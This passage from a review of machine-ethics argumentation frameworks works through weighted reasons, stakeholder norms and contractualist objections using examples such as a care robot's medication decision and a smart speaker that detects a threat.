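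Tucker, in *The Weight of Reasons*, separates weighing reasons from weighting them. An account of weighing describes how reasons combine into a verdict, while an account of weighting specifies how much each reason matters. Yu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation*, formalize weighing. They define a reason as a triple (g, x, y), in which a ground g, such as the danger to the child, supports option x against option y. Each reason has a justifying weight and a requiring weight. Neither weight can be negative, and at least one must be positive.

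Let J(x, y) be the total justifying weight of the reasons for x against y, and let R(x, y) be their total requiring weight. Then

x is permissible against y if J(x, y) ≥ R(y, x),

and x is permissible overall if this holds for every rival y. Tucker compares the procedure to a tournament, in which an option is permissible if it loses to none of its rivals.

Yu and colleagues turn the tournament into an argumentation framework by treating each option as an argument. The attacks follow from the weights:

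x attacks y if R(x, y) > J(y, x).

The permissible options are those that nothing attacks. Yu and colleagues call this set the initial extension. Dung's procedure for the grounded extension collects the same set in its first round. Later rounds add arguments that other arguments defend, but defence can't make an option permissible in Tucker's theory. If x attacks y, y is impermissible even if a third option attacks x.

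### The Café or Kid case

Yu and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a puzzle from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A man has promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way he sees a child in a burning building. He can keep his promise (Café), save the child but suffer severe burns (Save), or stand and watch (Bystander). If he had made no promise, he could permissibly stand and watch, because saving the child would injure him so badly. But since he did promise, he has no excuse for missing the appointment unless he saves the child. The puzzle is why the promise makes it wrong to stand and watch when the child's life, a much stronger reason, does not.

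The solution is to let a reason count in one comparison and not in another. Avoiding the burns is a reason to choose Bystander over Save, but not over Café, because the man avoids the burns in both Bystander and Café. The weights come from Tucker's book. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and no requiring weight. The child's life has 100 of each, and the promise has 25 of each.

| Comparison | First option (J, R) | Second option (J, R) | Result |
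|---|---|---|---|
| Café and Bystander | 25, 25 | 0, 0 | Only Café is permissible, since 25 ≥ 0 but 0 < 25 |
| Café and Save | 525, 25 | 100, 100 | Both are permissible, since 525 ≥ 100 and 100 ≥ 25 |
| Save and Bystander | 100, 100 | 500, 0 | Both are permissible, since 100 ≥ 0 and 500 ≥ 100 |

The only attack is from Café to Bystander, so the initial extension is {Café, Save}. The man may keep his promise or save the child, but he may not stand and watch.

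The paper's text gives Café a justifying weight of 0 against Bystander, but its table gives 25. Café is permissible against Bystander either way, because Bystander has no requiring weight. The table's figure fits the rest of the case better, because Café's 525 against Save is the sum of 500 for avoiding the burns and 25 for the promise.

With a single weight for each reason, Café would outweigh Save by 525 to 100, and saving the child would be wrong. Tucker's theory avoids this result by giving the burns no requiring weight, so they can make it permissible for the man to stay out without making it wrong for him to go in.

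### When some option is sure to be permissible

A tournament can end without an unbeaten player. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Every option loses once, so none is permissible, and the only preferred extension is the empty set. This can happen if different reasons count in different comparisons. Yu and colleagues therefore examine what follows if the reasons meet two conditions:

- Reason independence: each reason belongs to one option and counts in every comparison that involves that option.
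- Weight independence: a reason has the same two weights in every comparison in which it counts.

Together, these two conditions give each option one total justifying weight and one total requiring weight, regardless of which option it is compared with. This also leaves fewer totals to calculate. Ten options form 45 pairs, which would otherwise need 180 totals at four per pair, but under these conditions 20 are enough.

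The main theorem assumes both conditions, and also that the reasons are all balanced, with equal weights, or all justifying-heavy, with more justifying than requiring weight. The framework then has exactly one non-empty complete extension, where a complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. This extension is also the initial, grounded, preferred and stable one, so all these rules of acceptance agree. The proof depends on attacks carrying over from one option to the next. Write J(x) and R(x) for the totals of x. If x attacks y and y attacks z, then

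R(x) > J(y) ≥ R(y) > J(z),

so x attacks z as well. A chain of attacks can therefore never return to its starting point, and at least one option in a finite set is free of attack.

Café or Kid does not meet the theorem's conditions. Café's justifying weight is 525 against Save but only 25 against Bystander, which violates reason independence. The case also mixes a purely justifying reason with two balanced ones, so it is a counterexample to the paper's claim that every assignment of weights is justifying-heavy, balanced or requiring-heavy as a whole.

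The case does satisfy a different condition, ground independence, which Yu and colleagues define but leave for further analysis. Under this condition, each comparison ignores any ground that the two options share. At least one option is still always permissible if each ground has the same weights for every option it supports and its requiring weight never exceeds its justifying weight. Suppose x attacks y. Then the requiring weight of the grounds that only x has is greater than the justifying weight of the grounds that only y has, and therefore greater than their requiring weight too. Adding the shared grounds to both sides shows that x has more total requiring weight than y, so no option can attack the one with the most requiring weight. In Café or Kid, the total requiring weights are 100 for Save, 25 for Café and 0 for Bystander, so saving the child is permissible however bad the burns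 are.

Reasons with more requiring than justifying weight can produce dilemmas, in which two options attack each other and both are impermissible. A mutual attack needs R(x, y) > J(y, x) and R(y, x) > J(x, y). Adding the two gives

R(x, y) + R(y, x) > J(x, y) + J(y, x),

which is impossible if every reason has at least as much justifying as requiring weight. If all the reasons are requiring-heavy, then at least one of any two options attacks the other, and often both do.

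For example, suppose a nurse has promised each of two patients that she will sit with them at noon. If each promise has a justifying weight of 10 and a requiring weight of 10, she may keep either one, because 10 ≥ 10. If each has a justifying weight of 2 and a requiring weight of 10, both choices are wrong, because 2 < 10. In this second case, having made one promise does little to justify breaking the other. The framework has two preferred extensions, one for each patient. A designer who treated these as a free choice would miss that the nurse wrongs someone whatever she does.

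### Choosing among permissible options

An agent that may do several things still has to do one of them. Yu and colleagues first add attacks in both directions between any two options that do not already attack each other. Each permissible option then has a preferred extension to itself, which in this case gives {Café} and {Save}. They next rank the permissible options, preferring x to y if

J(x, y) − R(y, x) ≥ J(y, x) − R(x, y).

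Each side of the formula is the margin by which an option is permissible against the other. Yu and colleagues do not apply this rule to Café or Kid, but the numbers in their table are enough to work it out:

Café: 525 − 100 = 425
Save: 100 − 25 = 75

An agent that followed the rule would keep its appointment at the café and leave the child in the fire. Most people would say the man is allowed to do this, but few would call it the better choice. Saving the child is a standard example of a supererogatory act, one that is morally better than another permissible act and goes beyond duty.

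Moving the requiring weights to the other side of the formula shows what has gone wrong:

J(x, y) + R(x, y) ≥ J(y, x) + R(y, x)

The rule adds the two weights together, so Café beats Save by 550 to 200. Tucker separated the weights so that a person's own interests could excuse him without binding him, but the rule counts his interest in avoiding burns in full. If the burns had a justifying weight of b and the other numbers stayed the same, Café would score b + 50 and Save would score 200, so the agent would prefer to save the child only if b were below 150. It would therefore make small sacrifices but refuse the large ones that people admire most.

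Other rules give the opposite ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Daniel Muñoz's proposal that the option with more requiring weight is better, which favours Save by 100 to 25. Tucker and several others instead rank options that have the same moral status by giving reasons a third kind of weight, which Tucker calls commending weight. Both proposals can make saving the child better while leaving Café permissible.

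It also matters who would make the sacrifice. If a robot would damage only itself by entering the building, its designer has little reason to give that damage a justifying weight of 500. But a system that chooses on behalf of a person should not readily commit that person to severe burns, so a cautious rule makes more sense there.

Yu and colleagues apply the rule to a judge's decision about child custody, which does not involve self-sacrifice. The law requires the judge to serve the child's best interests but does not specify how much each fact should count. The child's closer bond with the father has weights of 7 and 3 in his favour, and the mother's better school district has weights of 6 and 2 in hers. Both options are permissible, because 7 ≥ 2 and 6 ≥ 3, but the father wins because his margin is 5 and the mother's is 3.

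When one parent also asks for shared custody, the parents' ability to cooperate supports it with a justifying weight of 1 and a second weight of 4. The justifying weight is too low against the case for either parent, so shared custody is impermissible. Raising it to 3 would make shared custody permissible. Yu and colleagues present the numbers as illustrations, and the method doesn't indicate whether 1 or 3 is correct. A written decision in this form would at least let a losing parent see which number to dispute.

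Selim Berker argues in *A Reason Itself Neither Requires nor Permits* that the distinction between the two weights is not well founded, and that attempts to support it with a pair of parallel definitions fail. A designer could still use two numbers for each reason because they reproduce the verdicts people give. But if Berker is right, the designer would have no independent way to check a justifying weight, and could only adjust it until the verdicts came out as expected.

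The framework also cannot represent arguments about the reasons themselves. Philosophers distinguish a disabler, which stops something from being a reason, from an attenuator, which makes a reason weaker. Coercion, for instance, may disable a promise. In the medication case, the patient's mistake about the drug could disable her refusal or only attenuate it. Attenuation would be a compromise that neither M nor K allowed. Yu and colleagues leave both ideas to future work. Each argument in their framework is a whole option, so a designer who learned of the mistake would have to change the weights by hand.

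### Weights on facts

Baldi and colleagues keep the facts and rules visible and assign numerical weights to the facts. In their encoding of the medication case, they give the principles "act beneficently" and "respect autonomy" no weights of their own, to avoid ranking ethical principles in advance. The program calculates each attack's weight from the facts behind it, and the user decides how much inconsistency to tolerate.

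The idea of tolerating inconsistency comes from weighted argumentation frameworks, in which every attack has a weight. The agent may ignore attacks whose combined weight stays within a limit, the inconsistency budget β. It then applies one of Dung's rules to the attacks that remain. Baldi and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three arguments, in which a attacks b with weight 2, b attacks c with weight 1, and c attacks a with weight 4. The cycle has no stable extension, but ignoring an attack can create one.

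| Ignored attacks | Cost | Stable extension |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None |
| b→c | 1 | {b, c} |
| a→b | 2 | {a, b} |
| a→b and b→c | 3 | {b, c} |
| c→a | 4 | {a, c} |

With a budget of 3, the paper ignores both a→b and b→c and mistakenly reports the extension {a, b}. Without b→c, nothing in {a, b} attacks c, so the set can't be stable. The only remaining attack is from c to a, which makes {b, c} the stable extension. The agent can get {a, b} by ignoring only a→b. A budget of 3 therefore allows both {a, b} and {b, c}, but {b, c} uses less of the budget because ignoring b→c alone uses only 1.

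In the full method, the weight of an attack depends on the facts in the attacking argument. The general definition allows different ways of combining those facts. Baldi and colleagues' program takes the minimum, so an argument is only as strong as its weakest fact. Principles have infinite weight, so they never lower the minimum. The program also sets the penalty for ignoring attacks to the largest of their weights instead of the sum, so ignoring both a→b and b→c would give a penalty of 2, not 3.

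### The medication case with numbers

Baldi and colleagues give the risk to the patient's health a weight of 0.7 and her refusal a weight of 0.9, to reflect how reluctant she is. The program needs whole numbers, so these become 7 and 9. The argument for giving the medication relies on the risk, and the argument for withholding it relies on the refusal:

Give: min(7, ∞) = 7
Withhold: min(9, ∞) = 9

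As in the version without numbers, each principle comes under attack only if there is both a risk and a refusal, so each attack uses both facts:

Attack on autonomy: min(7, 9) = 7
Attack on beneficence: min(9, 7) = 7

The two attacks are equally strong, so their strength gives no reason to prefer either principle. Combining the facts' weights differently, such as by adding or multiplying them, would also produce a tie because both attacks rest on the same two facts.

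The budget can't settle the conflict either. With a budget below 7, there are two stable extensions, one for each principle, just as there were without numbers. At 7, the agent can ignore both attacks and accept both principles, which adds a third extension. But the robot can't act on it, because it supports both giving the medication and withholding it. A larger budget never removes an extension, because the agent never has to ignore an attack. Budgets are useful when a framework has no extension, as in the three-argument cycle, but this framework already has two.

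Baldi and colleagues conclude that the numbers slightly favour withholding the medication, because 9 is greater than 7. The recommendation depends only on this comparison, not on the attack weights or the budget. If the refusal weighed 6, both attacks would weigh 6 and the case for giving the medication would still weigh 7, so the program would favour giving it.

The paper contains two different estimates of the risk. It describes a fuzzy-logic system, which turns graded inputs into a graded output, and gives a risk of 95% for a patient with a severity score of 90% and reduced mental capacity of 80%. The worked example assumes a risk of 0.7 for a patient with the same two scores. With the first estimate, the program would compare 95 with 90 and recommend giving the medication.

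Taking the minimum also means that adding a required fact can weaken an argument. Suppose the rule for giving the medication also required evidence that the drug works, and that this fact had a weight of 5. The argument for giving the medication would drop from 7 to 5. This makes sense when an argument needs all its facts, because doubt about any of them weakens it, but independent reasons should add up. If the drug would relieve pain as well as reduce the risk, the program could build a separate argument from pain relief, but it would not add the two weights. Yu and colleagues do add them, which is closer to Ross's balance of duties.

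A single weight also leaves less room for discretion than Tucker's pair. Suppose the justifying and requiring weights are both 7 for the patient's health and both 9 for her refusal. Giving the medication is then impermissible, because the justifying weight of her health (7) is less than the requiring weight of her refusal (9). If the justifying weight of her health is instead 10, both options are permissible, because 10 ≥ 9 and 9 ≥ 7, and the robot could leave the choice to a nurse. Single weights of 7 and 9 would show which reason is stronger, but not whether acting on the weaker one is wrong.

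### Whether harm and reluctance share a scale

A critic could object that the 7 and the 9 may not be comparable, because the 7 estimates physical harm and the 9 describes how firmly the patient refuses. Another nurse, who reserves 9 for patients who push the robot away, might give this patient a 6. That would reverse the recommendation, even though the risk and the patient's reluctance are the same.

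One reply is that both numbers measure how much a fact matters to the decision, and people often compare such things. Ross made a similar point about choosing between knowledge and pleasure. The reply works reasonably well for Yu and colleagues, who define their weights as strengths of reasons. It is less convincing for Baldi and colleagues, because their figure for risk comes from a system that estimates harm, and someone still has to decide how strong a reason a given risk provides. Using the raw numbers treats one point of risk as equal to one point of reluctance, which amounts to weighting beneficence against autonomy. Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid that weighting.

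Reluctance is also a doubtful measure of how much weight a patient's autonomy deserves. A competent adult who calmly declines a drug may have a stronger claim to respect than a delirious patient who fights it off, but the delirious patient would probably get the higher score. In this example, the patient's reduced mental capacity helps determine her risk of harm but does not reduce the weight of her refusal, which stays at 9.

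A designer could ask clinicians how great the risk would have to be before they would override a firm refusal, and adjust the scales for risk and refusal so that the two numbers are equal at that point. The comparison would then reproduce the clinicians' judgement in that case. It would still depend on which clinicians she asked, and matching their judgement at one point would not settle how to compare a mild refusal with a small risk.

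Using ranges instead of exact numbers can also help. Oren and Yun (2025), in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation*, note that people find it hard to give an argument a precise weight and tend to confuse its initial weight with how acceptable it seems after they consider the other arguments. Oren and Yun therefore ask for a range of acceptability for each argument. They then use gradual semantics (methods that give arguments degrees of acceptability) to narrow the ranges, correct irrational ones and work back to possible initial weights.

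In the medication case, suppose the risk has a weight between 5 and 7 and the refusal a weight between 8 and 10. The refusal outweighs the risk whichever values are chosen, which favours withholding. If the ranges are instead 6 to 9 and 7 to 10, they overlap, and either reason could outweigh the other. Using ranges avoids false precision, but it does not justify measuring harm and reluctance on the same scale.

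Replacing numbers with a ranking of values does not avoid the objection either, since a designer who ranks autonomy above beneficence has still compared them. A ranking also leaves out how much of each value is at stake, which numbers can represent.

The objection matters less when the verdict holds across a wide range of numbers, as it does in Café or Kid. With the other weights unchanged, Café and Save remain the only permissible options for any justifying weight of the burns of 75 or more. The same is true if the promise's two weights are equal, above 0 and no higher than 100. People who disagree widely about the numbers can therefore agree on what the man may do. The rule for choosing between Café and Save is more sensitive, since its result changes when the weight of the burns falls below 150.

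The medication recommendation is much more fragile, because the paper's two risk estimates are enough to reverse it. A designer could have the robot repeat the calculation with every set of weights that reasonable people might choose, and act alone only if the recommendation stayed the same. Here the recommendation would change, so the robot should leave the decision to a person, as Baldi and colleagues intended.

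## Combining the standards of several people

When the care robot leaves a decision to a nurse, it relies on her standards, but the patient, the hospital and the robot's manufacturer may have different ones. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem for autonomous devices in general. The manufacturer cares about its liability and reputation, the law regulates what the device may do, and users and bystanders are affected by what it does. Each is a stakeholder, a person or body whose standards the agent must take into account. Liao and colleagues argue that no stakeholder should set the standards alone, because the device would then favour that stakeholder's interests over everyone else's.

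A designer could ask every stakeholder for a verdict and follow the majority. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2022), in an earlier version of *The Jiminy Advisor*, describe a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a state where using the drug is a crime. The state wants the house to call the police, while the parents think the law should not be involved. If the manufacturer sides with the parents, the vote is two to one against calling.

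Suppose the manufacturer objected only because it believed the drug was legal there. A tally of verdicts does not record that belief, so correcting the belief leaves the vote unchanged. In an argumentation framework, the correction would attack the manufacturer's argument. The vote also depends on how the designer counts stakeholders, since listing the parents separately adds a vote but no new reason.

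People can also hold different standards in different roles. Liao and colleagues point out that pedestrians would prefer a self-driving car that kills its one passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather not buy one. Asking each person for one verdict would hide this conflict.

### The Jiminy Advisor

The Jiminy Advisor is a proposed component that advises an agent on moral questions. Each stakeholder supplies its norms in advance. There are three types: regulative norms impose obligations, permissive norms create exceptions, and constitutive norms classify facts, such as when a signature on a document counts as a contract. An argument starts from the facts, classifies them if necessary, and then applies an obligation or a permission.

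Two arguments conflict if the designer has listed their conclusions as incompatible. Facts take priority over classifications, and classifications over obligations, so the agent cannot conclude that something is true because it ought to be. Permissions also take priority over obligations, so they can serve as exceptions to them.

If no stakeholder has a norm that applies, the agent decides in its usual way. Otherwise the Jiminy works out which arguments each stakeholder would accept alone and checks for a moral dilemma, meaning that two incompatible obligations each appear in some extension. It then has three ways to resolve the dilemma:

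1. **Relating the arguments.** The Jiminy puts every stakeholder's arguments into one graph. This adds attacks between stakeholders but no new arguments.
2. **Pooling the norms.** It treats all the norms as one rule book, so that an argument can combine one stakeholder's classification with another's obligation. This adds arguments and any attacks that come with them.
3. **Setting priorities.** It applies its own rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in the circumstances. This removes some attacks and reverses others.

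If no dilemma remains at some stage, the Jiminy can recommend every obligation that appears in at least one extension at that stage.

### The smart speaker

Liao and colleagues work through an example in which a smart speaker collects recordings and detects a threat to many lives. Its manufacturer is registered in Norway. The example starts with four arguments.

| Argument | Stakeholder | Claim |
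|---|---|---|
| Comply | Law | The speaker is a manufactured device, so it should comply with the law |
| Protect | User | It collects user data, so it should protect users' privacy |
| Report | User | It has found a threat, so it should tell the authorities |
| Collect | Manufacturer | It has found a threat, so it should collect data without users' explicit permission |

Among the user's own norms, Protect attacks Report but Report does not attack Protect, so the user accepts only Protect. The accepted conclusion is Comply for the law and Collect for the manufacturer, and any two of Protect, Comply and Collect are incompatible.

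Relating the arguments adds mutual attacks between Protect and Comply, and between Protect and Collect. Collect also attacks Comply, which does not attack back. Leaving out the classifications and undisputed facts, the preferred extensions are {Collect, Report} and {Protect}. Comply is in neither because only Protect defends it against Collect, and Comply conflicts with Protect.

Pooling the norms produces a new argument. The manufacturer has a norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law requires companies that do business there to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Neither stakeholder can derive the obligation alone. The combined argument, GDPR, exchanges attacks with Collect and so defends Comply against it. There are now three preferred extensions:

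{Comply, Report, GDPR}
{Collect, Report}
{Protect, GDPR}

Pooling the standards made the dilemma worse in the original example but resolves it in a variant. Liao and colleagues replace the GDPR rule with a law that permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. This permission defeats both Protect and Collect, so the speaker should comply with the law and report the threat.

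In the original example, the Jiminy has to set priorities. Its rules put the law above the manufacturer whenever the speaker collects data. They also put the law above the user if there is a threat, and the user above the law otherwise. Comply now defeats Protect and Collect, and neither can defeat it in return. Collect also no longer defeats GDPR. The only remaining extension is {Comply, Report, GDPR}, so the speaker reports the threat and gives up protecting the user's privacy.

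Without a threat, the norms behind Report and Collect do not apply, and the user takes priority over the law. Protect therefore defeats Comply under the same definitions, so the speaker should protect privacy and follow the GDPR. This result is sensible, but it requires rejecting "comply with the law" while following a law. The encoding treats legal compliance and privacy as incompatible, although the GDPR exists largely to protect privacy. Stakeholders would need to supply much more specific norms before a real speaker could use them.

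### Who sets the priorities

The priority rules determine the outcome in the speaker example, and Liao and colleagues assume that the Jiminy already has them. A manufacturer that wrote the rules could put itself first whenever its profits were at stake. The design therefore shifts some power from those who supply the norms to whoever writes the priority rules.

Liao and colleagues guard against one way a party could give itself priority. Suppose the law takes priority in a life-threatening situation, and the state's norms classify almost anything as life-threatening. The state could then use its own classification to defeat anyone who disputed it. To prevent this, the Jiminy requires the classification to survive attack before any priority takes effect. This safeguard is only partial. If rival classifications attack each other, each survives in a different extension, so the state's preferred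 outcome remains possible.

The formal definition also gives some arguments priority without a rule from the Jiminy. It compares only the stakeholders that two arguments do not share. GDPR uses norms from the law and the manufacturer, while Collect uses only the manufacturer's. Since Collect's only stakeholder also supports GDPR, GDPR takes priority even if the Jiminy ranks the manufacturer above the law. A manufacturer that foresaw this could remove the argument against it by withholding its classification.

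For urgent decisions, Liao and colleagues suggest that the Jiminy start with the simplest stage and continue until time runs out, because the number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially. For sensitive decisions, stakeholders might prefer that it stop as soon as the dilemma disappears, so that it favours one of them only when necessary. If a dilemma survives every stage, the Jiminy can either let the agent choose freely or recommend the obligations from a largest set of extensions that contains no dilemma.

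Keeping each stakeholder's norms separate lets a designer add or remove a stakeholder and see who supported each decision. Stakeholders could instead try to agree on every answer before the device goes on sale, since they have to foresee the sensitive situations anyway. Liao, Pardo and colleagues reply, in an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, that the stakeholders may change during the device's lifetime.

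### Comparing values in the smart home

The 2019 version of the Jiminy handled ties differently, by associating arguments with values and comparing the values behind each extension. The version of the marijuana case below has the same two preferred extensions and results as the 2019 example, but its norms and values are made up here for illustration.

| Argument | Stakeholder's norm | Value | Attacks |
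|---|---|---|---|
| A | State: report crimes, so call the police | Legality | B, D |
| B | Parents: keep family matters private, so do not involve the police | Privacy | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer: assist investigations, so give the police the sensor data | Cooperation | B |
| D | Manufacturer: if no norm requires an alert, do nothing | Convenience | None |
| E | Parents: smoking harms a child's health, so alert her parents | Health | D |

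Nothing attacks E, and E defeats D because a norm does require an alert. A and C are compatible, but B conflicts with both. The preferred extensions are therefore {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The house alerts the parents in either case, so the only open question is whether to involve the police.

Suppose the value order is

legality > privacy > cooperation > health > convenience.

The extension that involves the police, {A, C, E}, has the values legality, cooperation and health. The other, {B, E}, has privacy and health. Two rules for comparing sets of values, S and T, give different answers:

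- Under the democratic rule, S is at least as good as T if, for every value in T, some value in S ranks at least as high.
- Under the elitist rule, S is at least as good as T if some value in T ranks at or below every value in S.

The democratic rule selects calling the police because legality ranks above both privacy and health, and nothing in {B, E} ranks as high as legality. The elitist rule produces a tie because both sets contain health, and no value in either set ranks lower. Despite its name, the democratic rule involves no voting. When the value order is complete, it compares only the highest value in each set, and the elitist rule compares only the lowest.

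The tie is odd because it results from a value nobody disputes. When Shams and colleagues compare plans, they avoid this kind of problem by ignoring goals that both plans achieve. If the house ignored health in the same way, the elitist rule would compare cooperation with privacy and select {B, E}. The democratic rule would still select {A, C, E}. The stakeholders could therefore agree on the facts, the norms and the value order but still disagree about calling the police because they prefer different rules for comparing sets.

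The journal version replaces the single value order with the Jiminy's context-dependent priorities, because stakeholders may not agree on one order. In 2022, Liao and colleagues treated a dilemma as resolved only when one extension remained, but the journal version also accepts several extensions if their obligations are compatible. Priorities can now reverse attacks as well as remove them. The 2022 definitions also allowed a stakeholder's own norms to rank stakeholders, but in the journal version only the Jiminy can do this.

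### Principles that no one could reasonably reject

Ranking stakeholders is a crude way to resolve a conflict because, if the law ranks above the user, a minor legal obligation can defeat the user's most serious objection. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) instead compares the strength of individual objections.

They base their framework on the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's version of contractualism. In this theory, an action is permissible if one can justify it to others by principles that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle, one considers how it would affect each person and whether anyone's objection is strong enough, compared with the objections to the alternatives. Three constraints determine which reasons count:

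- The reason must be personal, meaning that it concerns the interests of someone the principle affects. A claim that an old tree has value in itself would not qualify.
- The reason must be individual. A person can object to what the principle does to her, but not to its effect on total welfare.
- The reason must be generic, meaning that it would apply to anyone in the same position. A patient can object to a loss of privacy as any patient might, but not on the basis of an unusual personal dislike.

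Marcos-Vidal and colleagues use these constraints to simulate a negotiation between the people affected. For each person α, value v and relevant proposition p, the designer supplies two weights:

ValProp(α, v, p), how strongly α thinks p promotes or violates v
ValLimit(α, v), how strong this effect must be before α would raise it

The reason enters the discussion if

ValProp(α, v, p) ≥ ValLimit(α, v).

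Values therefore help to determine which arguments exist, whereas in Bench-Capon's framework they only determine which attacks succeed.

The program builds its arguments in ASPIC+, a structured argumentation system. Each argument normally includes one person's reason and other premises establishing that the person is entitled to raise it. For example, if an action physically injures one person, someone else cannot raise the injury as her own objection. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues recommend treating the premises about entitlement as settled facts, so that the participants argue only about morality.

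Each argument has the weight of its moral reason, and an attack fails if the attacking argument weighs less than its target. The program then calculates the grounded extension. It never adds weights, so ten objections of weight 2 cannot defeat one objection of weight 3.

An earlier method built a separate framework for each person and accepted only the arguments that survived in all of them. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider this too cautious. They imagine a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. If the owner's framework supports protecting the paint and the pedestrian's supports swerving, the two may share no verdict. Comparing the objections directly gives the obvious answer of swerving.

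### The secret cigarette

In their main example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker wants privacy. The information would let the partner make better-informed choices, which supports the partner's autonomy. The table gives the weight each person assigns to the information.

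| Value | Smoker | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

Every threshold is 2, so the filter removes only the partner's privacy reason. The smoker's autonomy reason passes, but it supports no argument because only the person who would receive the information can appeal to autonomy here. Two arguments about the action remain:

Do not tell: the information belongs to the smoker and is sensitive (3)
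Tell: the partner would receive the information and could use it (2)

The privacy argument defeats the argument for telling, which is too weak to defeat it back, so the robot should keep the secret. If the smoker explicitly consented, this would cancel the rule behind the privacy argument, and the robot should tell.

The verdict depends on small differences between the numbers. If the partner's autonomy had a weight of 3, the arguments would defeat each other and neither would be in the grounded extension. Doing nothing would then favour the smoker, just as it favoured one side in the medication case. If the weight were 4, the robot should tell. The robot should also tell if the smoker's privacy threshold were raised to 4, because that would remove the objection before the weights were compared.

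Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result by exaggerating their weights. They also have no principled account of how much weight an objection needs before it is reasonable to reject a principle. This is a serious gap, because a weight of 3 means only that the smoker's objection is stronger than an objection with a weight of 2. It doesn't follow that the weaker objection is unreasonable, or that the smoker and the partner use the scale in the same way.

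The weights also fit poorly with the requirement that reasons be generic. Anyone could appeal to privacy, but the strength of the objection depends on the particular smoker. An unusually secretive person would therefore have a stronger claim than someone else in the same position. A designer could instead assign standard weights to positions such as "owner of sensitive information". This would be closer to Scanlon's test and harder to manipulate, but the robot would be less responsive to what the people in the household care about.

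Marcos-Vidal and colleagues describe other limits of the framework. It gives a single verdict, without letting people reply to each other or revise their views. It evaluates one action at a time, so it could approve a series of small disclosures whose combined effect was harmful. It cannot discover a relevant value that is missing from its list, and calculations in ASPIC+ can be difficult for large problems. They suggest that a large language model could select the relevant arguments, but they have not analysed how much this would help. They also cite research suggesting that people trust social robots more when the robots use contractualist reasoning, though this does not show that the method's verdicts are right.

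### Whose standards count

The two frameworks would treat the marijuana case differently. In the Jiminy, the state is a stakeholder, and its norm against drug use is enough to produce an argument for calling the police. In the contractualist framework, the state's norm counts only if someone can turn it into a personal objection. A neighbour might object that the smoke makes her ill, but "the law prohibits it" doesn't describe how anyone would be affected if the house stayed silent. The teenager, who had no argument of her own in the worked example, could object to acquiring a criminal record. The house should not call the police unless someone has a stronger personal reason for involving them.

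Each approach therefore leaves out people or reasons that the other can include. The Jiminy considers only the stakeholders whose norms the designer collected. In the speaker example these are the manufacturer, the user and the law, so a guest whose voice the speaker records has no norms in the system. The contractualist framework should include the guest because the action affects her, but the designer still has to notice her and estimate her weights. The contractualist framework also excludes impersonal reasons, even ones many people would accept, such as preserving a species for its own sake.

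The value thresholds can also filter out the objections of someone who has learned not to complain, because she may assign low weights to her own interests. Another person in the same position may have a lower threshold and a much stronger claim. The Jiminy avoids this problem because a norm doesn't depend on how strongly its supporter feels, but it cannot distinguish a trivial complaint from a serious one by the same stakeholder.

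They also assign priority differently. The Jiminy gives one stakeholder's view priority in a given context, which suits cases where a stakeholder has authority or expertise. A hospital's fire regulations should probably take priority over a visitor's preferences about smoke alarms, however strong. The contractualist framework gives nobody priority in advance. This is fairer when two people have equal standing, as the smoker and the partner do, but it gives the robot no reason to defer to an expert or a legitimate authority.

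Neither framework counts how many people are on each side. One set of user norms in the Jiminy might represent a single customer or a million. The contractualist framework represents each person separately, but it compares their objections one at a time.

### Whether to add up objections

The case against adding objections together is that many minor benefits could then justify doing something terrible to one person. In Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an accident traps a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, where he suffers painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that many people are watching. Scanlon holds that the station should rescue him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint compares with his. If Jones's objection has a weight of 10 and each viewer's has a weight of 0.01, a program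 that added weights would leave him there if there were more than 1,000 viewers.

A related argument is that each viewer misses only part of a match, and nobody suffers a loss a thousand times as bad. Comparing individual objections also lets the agent justify its decision to the person who loses most, by pointing out that every alternative would have given someone else at least as strong a complaint.

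The case for adding up people's objections is clearest when the individual harms are equal. Suppose a rescue robot can save either one person or five others, and each has an objection of weight 10 to being left to die. In the contractualist framework, the argument for saving the one person and each of the five arguments for saving the others successfully attack each other. The grounded extension therefore contains none of these arguments, so the robot has no reason to save the larger group, which most people would regard as a mistake.

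Scanlon has a reply that does not require adding objections together. If the robot would do the same whether there were one person or five on the other side, each additional person could complain that her life had made no difference. The extra people can therefore decide the outcome, but only when the strongest objections on each side are equal. If the one person's objection had a weight of 10 and each of the five had an objection of 9, the robot would save the one.

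A compromise is to add up objections only when each is serious enough compared with the strongest objection on the other side, for example at least half as strong. Three objections of weight 6 can then defeat one of weight 10, because 6 is more than half of 10 and the total is 18. The viewers' complaints are far too weak to count, so they cannot defeat Jones's objection.

This rule can produce a cycle when there are more than two options. Suppose a robot can help only one of three groups:

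| Group | People | Weight of each objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Z | 10 | 3 | 30 |

Y defeats X by 18 to 10. Z defeats Y by 30 to 18, because Z's objections have a strength of 3, which is half the strength of Y's and enough for them to count. But X defeats Z, because X's objection has a strength of 10 and Z's objections, at less than half of that, do not count. Every group therefore loses to another, just as every option can lose in Tucker's tournament. Adding up all the objections would avoid the cycle and favour Z, while comparing only the strongest would favour X.

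These disagreements matter much more for a vehicle or an emergency service that affects large groups of strangers than for a household robot, which usually affects a few people and can often ask them what they want. In either setting, a designer could use the number of people affected to break ties, since that avoids the worst result of ignoring numbers and still protects Jones. Giving numbers more weight than this requires judging how many lesser harms can outweigh a greater one, and neither framework provides a way to do that.

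## Obtaining norms and priorities, and using them in learning agents

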